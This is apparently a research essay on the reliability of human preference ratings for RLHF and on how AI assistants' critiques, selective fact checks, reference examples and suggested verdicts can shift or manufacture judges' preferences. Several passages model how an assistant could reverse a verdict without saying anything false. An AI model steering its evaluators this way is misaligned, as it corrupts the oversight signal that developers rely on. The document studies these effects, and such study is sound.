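A test of stability over time requires scores from different occasions, and it is also uncertain how many of the 44 pairs meet that requirement. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, participants scored two answers from the same model to the same message. A model can easily give the same short reply twice, and several of the published examples come from the middle of a conversation. Some participants may therefore have scored two identical answers at once, which could show confusion about the task but not a change of mind. The "Hello" example, however, must cover at least two turns, because no single turn would have produced three answers from one model.

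Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scoring answers on a slider is more demanding than ranking them and makes a person's scores less precise. Someone might always prefer the same answer but score it 70 one day and 86 the next. That variation would affect a comparison only if it changed which answer ranked higher.

Still, the Kanye West example shows how much a rating task can leave for the judge to decide. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) describes a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. A judge may want the answer to be accurate, recommend a doctor, and avoid causing anxiety. The judge then has to decide which matters most. In two safety datasets, Buyl's team found that annotators had a great deal of this discretion and often used it arbitrarily. That doesn't prove they had no preferences, since an annotator can follow a firm personal value that the researchers'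 principles leave out.

### The same request in different words

To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that made the same request in different words. Most of the 281 pairs of ratings were fairly consistent, with 70.8% differing by no more than 15 points, but 16.7% differed by more than 30. In the most extreme case, one person rated two versions of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and gave one the maximum score for harm and the other zero.

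One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and not everyone would agree. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the second asks for detailed steps and doesn't rule out exploitation. A judge could reasonably consider the second more dangerous.

The averages help separate wording effects from random variation. The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so the group as a whole seemed to find one wording more harmful. The two app prompts averaged 48.2 and 49.3, although 22% of participants scored them more than 30 points apart. These differences mostly cancelled out, so they seem more likely to reflect noise, or people reading the prompts differently, than a framing effect.

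Harm ratings are also partly guesses about facts. Few people know whether a particular instruction would endanger a reactor, so technical wording may change what they believe about the danger without changing how much they care about safety. Because participants rated prompts instead of answers, these results are only indirect evidence of which AI outputs people prefer.

### Does inconsistency change the verdict?

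Ghafouri and colleagues also examined what happens to the PluriHarms results when the least consistent raters are gone. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected if the same rater's scores were grouped at random

Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Removing the high-ratio raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the results toward permissive judgments.

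But the ratio compares scores for different prompts, not repeated scores for the same prompt. Suppose one prompt asks how to hurt oneself and another asks which household items are dangerous, so as to avoid them. A rater who gives both prompts 90 looks consistent, while one who gives them 95 and 20 looks inconsistent, even if the second rater would give the same scores next week. The second rater also has a lower average, so people who distinguish carefully between prompts could produce the link between inconsistency and permissiveness.

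Removing half of the raters will also change some verdicts. In simulated panels of five, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half took part, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. The verdicts depend on who the raters are, but this doesn't show that the excluded raters lacked preferences.

### Inattention and noise

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain inconsistent ratings, because the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits explain very little of the difference in consistency between raters, so developers can't easily screen out the inconsistent ones.

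This argument addresses people who ignore the whole task, but not brief lapses in attention. A careful participant may still give a greeting an arbitrary score because it is dull. The link between inconsistent ratings and content is also weaker than it looks, because models repeat short, generic replies more often than long ones. Such replies are therefore likely to be common among repeated items whether or not people rate them less consistently.

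Another objection is that the inconsistencies are real but are only noise, which a better statistical model could handle, for instance by estimating each rater's reliability. Ghafouri's team replies that the four types call for different treatment. Developers can learn from a constructed preference if they keep the wording fixed, but they can't learn from a non-attitude under any wording, and a single measure of noise doesn't distinguish the two. That is a good argument for finding out why ratings vary. Their further claim, that the errors lean toward permissiveness and so don't cancel out, is less secure because it rests on the inconsistency ratio. They leave open how common these problems are and whether filtering would improve reward models.

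### Choice blindness

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published an experiment in which people chose between two faces. The experimenters then secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one and asked people to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and they often gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had never made. The researchers called this choice blindness. In later work on moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

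In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the experiment to AI feedback. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public RLHF dataset. After some choices, participants saw a new page with only the answer they had selected and were asked why it was better. In four of the 20 comparisons, they instead saw the rejected answer and were told they had selected it. Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people reported none.

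One participant had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's title of "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate.

But that example isn't typical, since only 42 of the 182 undetected swaps led to explanations that matched the substituted answer. Another 69 explanations matched the answer the participant had really chosen, and the other 71 were too vague to match either. (Language models coded the explanations, with manual checks.) Nine people who had reported no swaps also described the trick in a questionnaire afterward. Some participants therefore remembered their choice or suspected a swap without saying so. Wu argues that this makes no practical difference, because annotation platforms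 record labels and not private doubts. But it matters to whether people have preferences, since someone who stays quiet about a swap may still prefer the original answer.

The experiment gives good reason to distrust people's explanations of their choices. If someone can explain a choice they didn't make as readily as one they did, the explanation is poor evidence of what caused the choice. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had people choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none mentioned position as a reason. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues also found only weak correlations between the qualities participants called important beforehand and the reasons they later gave for choosing a model, although differences between conversations could explain this.

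The first choice may still have had a basis. A person can like an answer because it is clear, forget its exact wording, and then trust a page that labels one answer as their choice. Participants in Wu's experiment had only just read the texts, had no stake in them, and couldn't see both answers again. They agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so many of the comparisons may also have been close. Wu would have had to ask participants to choose again to find out whether they had stable preferences, but leaves that to future work.

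The 91% also doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, because in ordinary data collection nobody swaps the judge's choice before it goes into the dataset. Wu tested the effect of wrong labels separately by reversing some of them before training reward models. Reversing about 16% of labels for a small model, or 33% for a larger one, halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps did much less damage. Judges without a preference would do less harm than reversed labels, because about half of their random choices would be right by chance. But if people are most likely to lack a preference when two answers are close, their arbitrary labels will fall mostly on the pairs where the reward model is most sensitive to wrong labels.

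Choice blindness can also change what people want. People who accepted a swapped face as their own choice carried the altered preference into later choices. When experimenters secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, those people shifted their voting intentions. Many of them presumably had political views before the experiment, so already having a preference did not fully protect it from false information about what they had said.

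### Do people make the same choice again?

The most direct test is to show people the same answers later and see whether they choose the same one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They chose the same answer 74% of the time when they had originally called it "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable and left them out when they trained and tested their reward model.

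These people judged answers to their own questions, so they had more reason to care than most paid raters. The sample is small, but the result suggests that many unassisted choices are unstable even under good conditions.

How many of these choices reported a preference is harder to say. Suppose that people have a favorite in every comparison and pick it with probability p each time. Leaving aside repeats in which they called the answers about the same, the two choices will match with probability

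p² + (1 − p)²

which is 68% if p is 80%. On this account, everyone has a preference and reports it with some noise. Now suppose instead that a share s of the choices come from perfectly stable preferences and all the others are coin flips. The two choices will match with probability

s + (1 − s) / 2

which is 68% if s is 36%. On this account, nearly two-thirds of the choices report no preference at all. Even a third session wouldn't settle the matter, because both accounts predict that all three choices will match 52% of the time.

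Some other ratings seem more stable. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator re-rated a set of images after six months. The agreement score between the two rounds was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and most of the changed ratings moved by one level. The researchers think the annotator had become more critical of errors in how the images represented people. If so, some of the disagreement reflects a preference that developed with experience, as it did for the mother who had already owned a stroller.

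In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated rating fell within one point of the original on a five-point scale. Two random ratings would be that close about half the time, but random raters would be unlikely to stay that close over many repeats. The annotators were consistent with themselves even though they often disagreed with each other, especially about whether two answers had similar meanings. However, similarity is a property of the texts, so a judge can assess it without deciding which answer is better.

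Because unassisted choices are unstable, a study has to show that verdicts change more with assistance than they do when people simply judge again. If the ten ChatGPT users had worked with an assistant in their second session and it had not influenced them at all, about 32% of their verdicts would still have differed from the first session, and a researcher could easily have blamed the assistant. Any additional changes would still be ambiguous if most of them involved answers that people had called only "slightly better", because in those cases the assistant may have had no real preference to replace.

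## How could an AI assistant create a preference?

An AI assistant can influence a verdict in at least four ways. A fact check changes what the judge believes about an output. A critique can change how much weight the judge gives to each feature. A reference example, such as a model answer shown next to the outputs, changes what the judge compares them with. A suggested verdict gives the judge an answer before the judge has worked one out. One piece of help often does several of these things. For example, a critique may report an error, stress why such errors matter, and recommend the other output.

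Researchers developed theories about these routes using consumer goods, gambles, exam scores and job offers. None of the experiments below involved an AI assistant, so applying their results to assistants is an inference.

### Two critiques with the same result

Suppose a judge scores two outputs out of 10. Output A gets 8 for thoroughness and 4 for readability, and output B gets 5 and 8. If the judge puts a weight of w on thoroughness and the rest on readability, the outputs are worth

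A = 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w

B = 5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w

This is a small version of Lang and Forré's sum, with the scores as the judge's beliefs and the weights as the judge's values.

At first the judge cares equally about both features, so w is 0.5 and B wins by 6.5 to 6. One critique stresses how much thoroughness matters, without adding any facts about A or B, and moves w to 0.65. Another points out an important omission in B that the judge had missed, so the judge lowers B's thoroughness from 5 to 3 and keeps w at 0.5. The last column gives the chance of choosing A under the Bradley-Terry formula.

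| | w | A | B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 0.38 |
| Critique stresses thoroughness | 0.65 | 6.6 | 6.05 | 0.63 |
| Critique exposes an omission in B | 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.62 |

Both critiques make the judge likely to choose A, and a developer who sees only the labels can't tell which one the judge read. But after the first critique, A wins only because the judge's weights have changed, whereas after the second it wins under the original weights.

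The difference matters once the reward model scores other answers. Suppose two answers with no hidden omissions score (8, 5) and (6, 8) for thoroughness and readability. The judge's original weights favor the second by 7 to 6.5. A reward model that has learned a weight of 0.65 for thoroughness would favor the first by 6.95 to 6.7. If the critique produced that weight, developers will be training the next system to write more thoroughly and less readably than this judge wanted.

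But a change in weights doesn't prove that the critique created the preference. The judge may have forgotten that the reader is a nurse checking a dose, for whom an incomplete answer is worse than a clumsy one. A critique that reminds the judge of this could move w to 0.65 because that weight fits the judge's own values. On Fischhoff's middle view, such a critique helps the judge work out a specific preference from values they already have.

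### Fact checks

An assistant can change the verdict by choosing which facts to check, even if its checks are correct and the judge's weights stay the same. Suppose A also has an omission that would lower its thoroughness score from 8 to 6, but the assistant checks only B. The judge picks A by 6 to 5.5. If the judge knew about both omissions, they would pick B by 5.5 to 5, so the verdict is the opposite of what the judge's own values imply.

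In this case, the evaluator already has a preference, and the label records it incorrectly. This is an ordinary measurement error that a second fact check could correct. A fact check can't correct the label if the critique supplied the weights the evaluator gave to each consideration.

A fact check can also bring in the assistant's own standard, because whether B omits something depends on what an answer to this question should include.

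### Critiques and the order of questions

Query theory explains how the order of considerations could change a judgment even when the considerations stay the same. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed it in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007) to explain the endowment effect, in which people ask more for an object they own than they would pay to get it. Most researchers had attributed this gap to a dislike of losing things.

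Johnson, Häubl and Keinan proposed that people work out a price by asking themselves questions one at a time, such as why they should own a mug and why they shouldn't. People think of more and richer answers to the first question, partly because attention is limited and partly because the first answers make later ones harder to recall. Sellers start with the reasons to own the mug and buyers with the reasons against, so sellers arrive at higher prices.

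To test this, the researchers asked people to list their thoughts as they decided, and scored the order of each list:

order score = 2 × (median position of thoughts that lower the value − median position of thoughts that raise it) / number of thoughts

The score is 1 if every thought in favor of the object comes before every thought against it, and −1 if the order is reversed. Sellers averaged 0.62 and buyers 0.26, so both groups tended to begin with the object's good points, but sellers did so more strongly. This pattern is weaker than the simplest version of the theory suggests.

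Those scores show only that order and price are correlated. Changing the order provides stronger evidence. When the researchers told people to start with the question they would normally have considered second, so that sellers thought first about the drawbacks of owning the object, the endowment effect shrank or disappeared. Nobody received new information about the object, so if sellers had held a fixed price in advance, reversing the two questions shouldn't have changed it.

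A critique that opens with B's lack of detail may affect a judge in the same way, by leading the judge to ask first what is missing. The judge would then find more gaps in B and, when considering readability later, think of fewer points in B's favor. If so, two critiques that make the same accurate points in a different order should sometimes produce different verdicts, which is easy to test.

The effect is likely to differ from the one in the endowment experiment for two reasons. First, people who price a mug search their memories, where one thought can block another, but a judge can reread the outputs, which should weaken the effect of order. Second, however, a critique supplies answers as well as questions, and may supply many more answers on one side than the judge would have thought of alone.

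### Critiques and salience

Salience theory explains how a feature can influence a choice more because it stands out. *Salience and Consumer Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2013) introduces the theory with a shopper who thinks a French wine is 50% better than an Australian one. The shopper buys the Australian wine in a shop, where it costs $10 and the French costs $20, but orders the French in a restaurant, where the same wines cost $50 and $60. The differences in price and quality are the same in both places, but the $10 price difference looks small next to $60.

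They measure how much a feature stands out by comparing its level in one option, a, with its average across the options, ā:

salience = |a − ā| / (a + ā)

Salience therefore rises as an option moves away from the average, and the same gap stands out less when all the levels are higher. In the shop, the French wine's price has a salience of 5/35, or 0.14. If we give the Australian wine a quality of 1 and the French wine 1.5, the French wine's quality has a salience of 0.25/2.75, or 0.09, so its price stands out more. In the restaurant, the salience of its price drops to 5/115, or 0.04, so its quality stands out more. The Australian wine's price also stands out more in the shop, and its quality stands out more in the restaurant.

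The shopper then gives extra weight to whatever stands out. The more salient feature's normal weight is multiplied by 2/(1 + δ) and the other's by 2δ/(1 + δ), where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the shopper. At δ = 1, salience has no effect. As δ approaches 0, the shopper comes to notice only the more salient feature.

The rule comes from an earlier model of gambles by the same economists, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012). In *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, people rank the possible outcomes by salience and multiply the weight of each by δ for every step down the ranking. The economists use the model to explain why most people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, even though the gamble is worth $9 more on average. The gamble offers a 33% chance of an extra $100, worth $33, against a 1%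 chance of losing $2,400, worth $24. But getting nothing instead of $2,400 is the most salient outcome, and getting $2,500 instead of $2,400 ranks second. The comparison becomes 33δ against 24, so anyone whose δ is below about 0.73 takes the sure money.

If we remove the 66% chance of $2,400 from both options, people choose between a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 34% chance of $2,400. Most now choose the $2,500. The difference between the options is the same as before, but both can now leave people with nothing. The outcome that stands out most is now winning $2,500 when the other option pays nothing.

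Bordalo and colleagues think that salience also explains the preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found. People see two bets side by side when they choose but consider each one separately when they set a price, so different outcomes stand out. On this account, the reversals come from the change of context, not from a difference in kind between choosing and pricing.

For a judge with a δ of 0.54, the theory gives roughly the example's change from w = 0.5 to w = 0.65 if thoroughness becomes the more salient feature. But the formula calculates salience only from the options' own levels of each feature. Those levels make readability more salient for both A (0.20 against 0.10) and B (0.14 against 0.13), and a critique that praises thoroughness doesn't change them. To apply the theory to critiques, we have to assume that words can direct attention as contrast does. This is plausible,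 and the psychologists' definition of salience that Bordalo's team quotes covers anything that draws attention to one part of a situation over another, but the team's model doesn't establish it.

### Reference examples

A reference example does change the numbers in the formula, because adding an option moves the averages. Bordalo and colleagues give the example of a good toaster for $20 and a somewhat better one for $30. Most people in experiments choose the cheaper one. When a marginally better toaster for $50 is added, they switch to the $30 one, even though they have learned nothing about the first two. The $30 toaster no longer looks expensive because its price was above the average of the two but is below the average of the three.

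We can apply the same formula to the thoroughness and readability of outputs A and B. Suppose a judge weights the two features equally and has a δ of 0.5, so that the more salient feature counts for twice as much as the other. When the judge sees only A and B, readability stands out and B wins by 7 to 5.3. Now suppose the assistant adds a fluent but empty answer that scores 0 for thoroughness and 9 for readability. High readability is now common among the three, so thoroughness stands out for both A and B, and A wins by 6.7 to 6. The reversal depends on the exact numbers, and B would stay ahead if the added answer scored 1 and 8. Still, an assistant could reverse a verdict this way without saying anything about either output.

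A reference example can also help judges understand a feature whose level means little on its own. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked students how much they would pay for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 for the first or $20 for the second, while those who saw both offered $19 and $27. Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. Seeing both dictionaries makes the number of entries easier to evaluate, so it counts for more.

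In a later experiment in the same series, 202 students priced two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%. The other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. All the students learned that lower distortion meant better sound. Half also learned that most players have ratings between 0.002% and 0.012%. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, report the average prices:

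| | Player with 5 discs, better sound | Player with 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|
| Seen together, no range | $228 | $204 |
| Seen alone, no range | $212 | $256 |
| Seen together, with range | $222 | $186 |
| Seen alone, with range | $222 | $177 |

When students saw the 20-disc player alone, adding one sentence about the range of sound quality on the market lowered the price they put on it from $256 to $177, and the reversal disappeared. This looks like a case of revealing a preference, because the students presumably wanted good sound all along and could use the range to tell which player had it. But the range only showed how the player ranked among others. Someone who buys a CD player for the music has reason to care about whether they would hear the difference, and some of the students may have started to care about a number without knowing that.

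Hsee and colleagues also asked 294 students to rate an applicant's potential to succeed in college from her score on an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one score. Some students also learned the average score, and others the best and worst scores. The average ratings, out of 10, were:

| What students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
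| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students without a reference hardly distinguished the best score from the worst. Those given the average mostly sorted applicants into good and bad, and only those given the full range separated all four scores. A judge who rates one AI output without help may be like the students who had no reference, and example answers of known quality could make the ratings much more informative.

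An assistant that picks the examples can influence people's evaluations because it sets the range they use for comparison. Hsee and colleagues note that scores of 610 and 590 on a business school admissions test will seem further apart to someone who believes scores run from 550 to 650 than to someone who believes they run from 400 to 800. They cite a 1991 finding by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron that changing the range affected people's evaluations only of unfamiliar things. An assistant's choice of examples should therefore have the least effect on judges who know the kind of output well.

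In RLHF, judges usually compare two outputs, so each output already serves as a reference for the other. Hsee's work suggests that the comparison itself can change the verdict. A judge who sees two answers side by side may notice that one cites six sources and the other four, and give the difference some weight. Most users will read only one answer, so they would never notice this difference.

Explaining one feature can have a similar effect to adding an example. Hsee asked 98 students to price televisions that had scores for picture clarity and warranty, without saying what units the scores used. The television with the clearer picture got the higher average price whether students saw the two together or separately. When Hsee explained that the warranty score was a number of months, students who saw both televisions still offered more for the clearer picture, but those who saw only one tended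 to offer more for the longer warranty. The higher price for the longer warranty could have been chance, but the change between seeing the televisions together and separately was too large for chance to explain easily. An assistant that explains a program's speed in plain terms but leaves its security as an unexplained score could similarly lead a judge to favor speed.

### Suggested verdicts

When an assistant suggests a score of 8, the judge may anchor on it, as the students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's study anchored on the prize when they priced bets. A suggestion that A is better than B gives the judge no number to adjust from, but it may determine which question the judge considers first. If query theory applies, a judge who has just read "A is better" will begin by looking for A's strengths.

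A suggestion can also work in less interesting ways. A judge who knows that the assistant is usually right about facts may reasonably treat its verdict as evidence that B has a flaw, which is the belief route again. A judge who wants to finish quickly may click the suggested answer without changing any belief or preference, so the label is not evidence of what the judge wants.

A suggestion that only decides a close choice could have larger effects, because people tend to adjust their values to fit the option they are leaning toward. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (2004), Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak asked 80 students to rate how desirable various job features were and how important commute, office, vacation and salary were to them. After an unrelated task, the students received imaginary job offers from two companies. Splendor offered an 18-minute commute and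 a private office, but slightly below-average pay and little vacation. Bonnie's Best offered better pay and more vacation, but a 40-minute commute and a cubicle.

The researchers also put one company in a fun part of town and the other in a dull industrial area. When Splendor had the good location, 92% of students chose it. When it had the bad one, 72% chose Bonnie's Best. Location is a good reason to choose a job, but it is no reason to care more about having a private office. Yet when the students rated the other features again, those who chose Splendor tended to rate commute and office as more important than they had before, and those who chose Bonnie's Best tended to rate them as less important. Salary was the only feature whose importance didn't follow this pattern.

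Simon and colleagues call this a coherence shift. In their model, the considerations in a decision form a network. Considerations that support the same option strengthen each other and weaken opposing ones, and the options also strengthen the considerations that support them. The network settles when everything on one side is strong and everything on the other is weak. A small influence can decide which option people favor, and the process then makes that option's advantage look larger than it was. The students' confidence averaged over 4 on a scale that went up to 5, although the offers were fairly even without the location.

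In a second experiment, the researchers removed the difference in location and tested whether the shift happens before people commit to a choice. They told another 80 students to wait to decide because a third company might buy one of the two employers and cancel its new jobs. Ratings made during the wait showed a detectable shift only among students who later chose Bonnie's Best. On a combined measure of desirability and importance, where lower numbers favor that company, these students went from −0.11 before the offers to −0.23 during the wait and −0.27 after choosing. Students who chose Splendor went from 0.07 to 0.08 to 0.11, and the first change was too small to distinguish from chance.

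The two groups already differed in the direction of their later choices before they saw any offers. Their existing values helped determine what they chose, and the shift exaggerated those values. Simon and colleagues say their results aren't evidence of preference reversals. They used features for which more is always better or always worse, such as pay and commuting time, so no one was likely to start preferring a low salary. Their earlier studies of legal cases, which had more abstract and ambiguous arguments, produced larger shifts. Judging whether an AI's answer is too cautious or too friendly seems closer to the legal cases.

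A coherence shift might change how a judge chooses between outputs A and B. The judge starts with a weight of w = 0.5 on thoroughness, which puts B ahead by 6.5 to 6. Suppose the assistant recommends A, and the recommendation is worth 0.6 points to the judge, so that A moves ahead by 6.6 to 6.5. The judge now leans toward A, and w drifts up to 0.6 to match. At that weight, A beats B by 6.4 to 6.2 without the extra 0.6 points. If the assistant withdrew its recommendation, the judge would still pick A, and could sincerely explain that thoroughness matters more. Asking this judge for reasons or a confidence rating would not reveal that the recommendation had caused the change.

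Coherence shifts also make the two critiques in the table harder to distinguish. The location of a job is a fact, like the omission in B, and it changed the weights of unrelated features. A judge who learns of the omission may therefore also come to care a little less about readability, which would move w away from 0.5. So even an accurate fact check could slightly change the judge's values, although A would have won here without that change.

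### Judges with no ranking to report

So far the judge has started with an exact weight. A more realistic judge might know only that thoroughness and readability both matter and that neither should dominate. Suppose this judge's values confine w to the range from 0.45 to 0.70 and settle nothing further. A and B are worth the same when

4 + 4w = 8 − 3w

which gives w = 4/7, or about 0.57. This is inside the range. At 0.45, B wins by 6.65 to 5.8, and at 0.70, A wins by 6.8 to 5.9. Both rankings are compatible with everything the judge values, so the judge has no held preference between A and B.

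This judge's values are consistent with both w = 0.5 and w = 0.65. If the judge settles on 0.65 after reading the critique that stresses thoroughness, the critique has created a new preference without contradicting an existing one. For a different judge, whose values confine w to between 0.45 and 0.55, B wins throughout the range. If the same critique moved that judge to 0.65, it would have replaced an existing preference with its opposite, which is a more serious fault.

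The critique that exposes the omission also gives the undecided judge a ranking. Once B's thoroughness falls to 3, B is worth 8 − 5w, and the tie moves to w = 4/9, or about 0.44. That is just below the bottom of the judge's range, so A now wins at every permitted weight, though only by 5.8 to 5.75 at the lowest. The critique did not make up this ranking, which follows entirely from the judge's own values and a fact about the output.

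The critique that stresses thoroughness may appear to improve data quality. If the undecided judge works alone and lands on a different weight each time, with every weight in the range equally likely, the judge will choose A about 51% of the time, and the reward model will correctly learn to score the two outputs almost equally. If the critique moves w to 0.65 every time, the judge will choose A about 63% of the time. The labels will be more consistent, but the reward model will give A a lead of 0.55 that came from the assistant.

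## What happens to subjective judgments when an AI assists?

Several experiments have given people an AI's suggestions while they judged something with more than one defensible answer. The suggestions usually changed their answers. A changed answer reveals what the judge already valued only if they learned something about the item and applied the standards they already had. They may instead have deferred to the AI without coming to share its view, or constructed a new view.

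### Suggested labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 online annotators. In the main experiment, annotators read excerpts from conversations in which New Yorkers talked about COVID-19 vaccines and the help available to them. They ticked whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Family & Friends" for an influence on someone's health decisions. Each label had a written definition, but annotators often disagreed about which labels applied.

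Five annotators labeled each of 200 excerpts in every condition. The control group had no help. A second group saw GPT-4's labels below the excerpt under the words "Suggested tags", and a third group also learned that the tags came from an AI. For a fourth group, the form highlighted GPT-4's labels. The researchers then measured how many of GPT-4's labels the annotators had also chosen:

overlap = suggested labels that enough annotators chose / all suggested labels

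For the control group, they used the labels that GPT-4 suggested to the others.

| Annotators who had to choose the label | Overlap without help | Overlap with GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

At the usual threshold of three out of five annotators, the overlap more than doubled. Individual annotators' choices probably changed less than that. If each annotator had the same independent chance of choosing a suggested label, raising that chance from 45% to 70% would raise the share of suggested labels with a majority from about 41% to 84%. Majority voting works well when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes tend to cancel out, but it amplifies the effect of a suggestion that pushes everyone in the same direction.

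GPT-4's suggestions did not save time. Annotators spent 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt with the suggestions and 54 seconds without them, although the assisted groups had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Assisted annotators reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the community. They failed the basic comprehension questions about as often as the control group, so they don't seem to have stopped reading.

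Schroeder and colleagues also tested what happens when someone uses the assisted labels to grade the AI. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the AI's labels that the annotators also chose) and recall (the share of the annotators' labels that the AI also chose):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4's labels scored 0.47 on average against the unassisted labels, and the same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 against those from annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. When the researchers repeated the test with suggestions from Meta's Llama, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. A developer who tested either model against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions would have rated it far higher than a developer who used labels collected independently.

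The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude about the New Yorkers from the labels. Unassisted annotators found only 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, making data the rarest of three personal motivations. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19, as many as they found for wanting to get back to normal. A health department could plan quite different campaigns from these two sets of labels.

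We can't assume that 4 is the right number. With 20 boxes, annotators can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may remind them of a label they agree fits, which would be learning. But Schroeder and colleagues point out that GPT-4 may also understand some labels differently from the annotators. For example, one reader may count a cousin's bad reaction to the vaccine as data, while another counts only published research. If an annotator had never considered where to draw that line, adopting GPT-4's would be construction.

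Deference probably explains part of the change. All five annotators agreed on a suggested label most often (38% of the time) when the form highlighted it. Highlighting adds no information about the excerpt, so if the difference isn't chance, learning can't explain it. Another check would be to grade Llama against the labels from annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions. Llama's score should also rise if those annotators had learned to apply the definitions better, but much less if they had deferred to GPT-4. The researchers report each model's score only against labels that the same model helped produce.

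### Agreement without a shared view

Annotators who have all seen the same suggestion may agree because of it, yet researchers often treat agreement among annotators as a sign that their labels are reliable.

Suppose that judges have no opinion about which of two outputs is better. An assistant recommends one of them, and each judge follows the recommendation with probability f and otherwise flips a coin. A judge then gives the assistant's answer with probability (1 + f)/2, and two judges agree with probability

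((1 + f) / 2)² + ((1 − f) / 2)² = (1 + f²) / 2

Suppose judges with no preference between two options pick one at random. Any two of them agree half the time. If each judge independently adopts the assistant's choice 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random, two judges agree 68% of the time, and the assistant appears to be right 80% of the time. A developer would see better agreement and a fairly accurate assistant, even though none of the judges has a preference.

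Correcting for chance doesn't solve this. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. If the assistant recommends each side equally often, alpha in this example rises from 0 to f², or 0.36. The correction only accounts for agreement between judges who guess independently, and these judges are no longer independent.

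A shared critique can have a similar effect without recommending an answer. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, four raters shared an AI critique that contained no score, and only two of them looked at the paper they were rating. When the same AI scored that paper from its own critique, it gave an 8, well above the raters' scores, so they had not simply guessed the AI's verdict. This is only an illustration because it involves a single paper.

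### Changing a first answer

Schroeder and colleagues compared different groups of people, so their results can't show whether anyone gave up an answer they had already reached. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had each person answer twice. They showed each of 124 people in the United States short extracts from three news articles about the same event, without naming the publishers, and asked whether each one leaned left, center or right. After each answer, participants saw a GPT-4 model's label with an explanation and answered again. Half got a one-sentence explanation, and the other half got three points.

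The researchers compared the answers with the political leaning that AllSides, a site that rates media bias, assigns to the publisher. They use this rating as a convention and don't claim that it is correct for each article. The AI matched it only 49% of the time, which let the researchers see how people responded to labels that fit the convention and labels that didn't:

| | People who matched the publisher's rating before seeing the AI's label | After |
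|---|---|---|
| AI matched the rating | 68% | 76% |
| AI diverged from the rating | 26% | 18% |

The AI moved people's answers away from the publisher's rating about as much as toward it. The share of answers that matched the rating was 47% both before and after the AI's help. People's confidence still rose from 5.29 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale, by almost the same amount whether or not the AI matched the rating. Greater confidence is therefore poor evidence that the AI's help made an answer more accurate by this standard.

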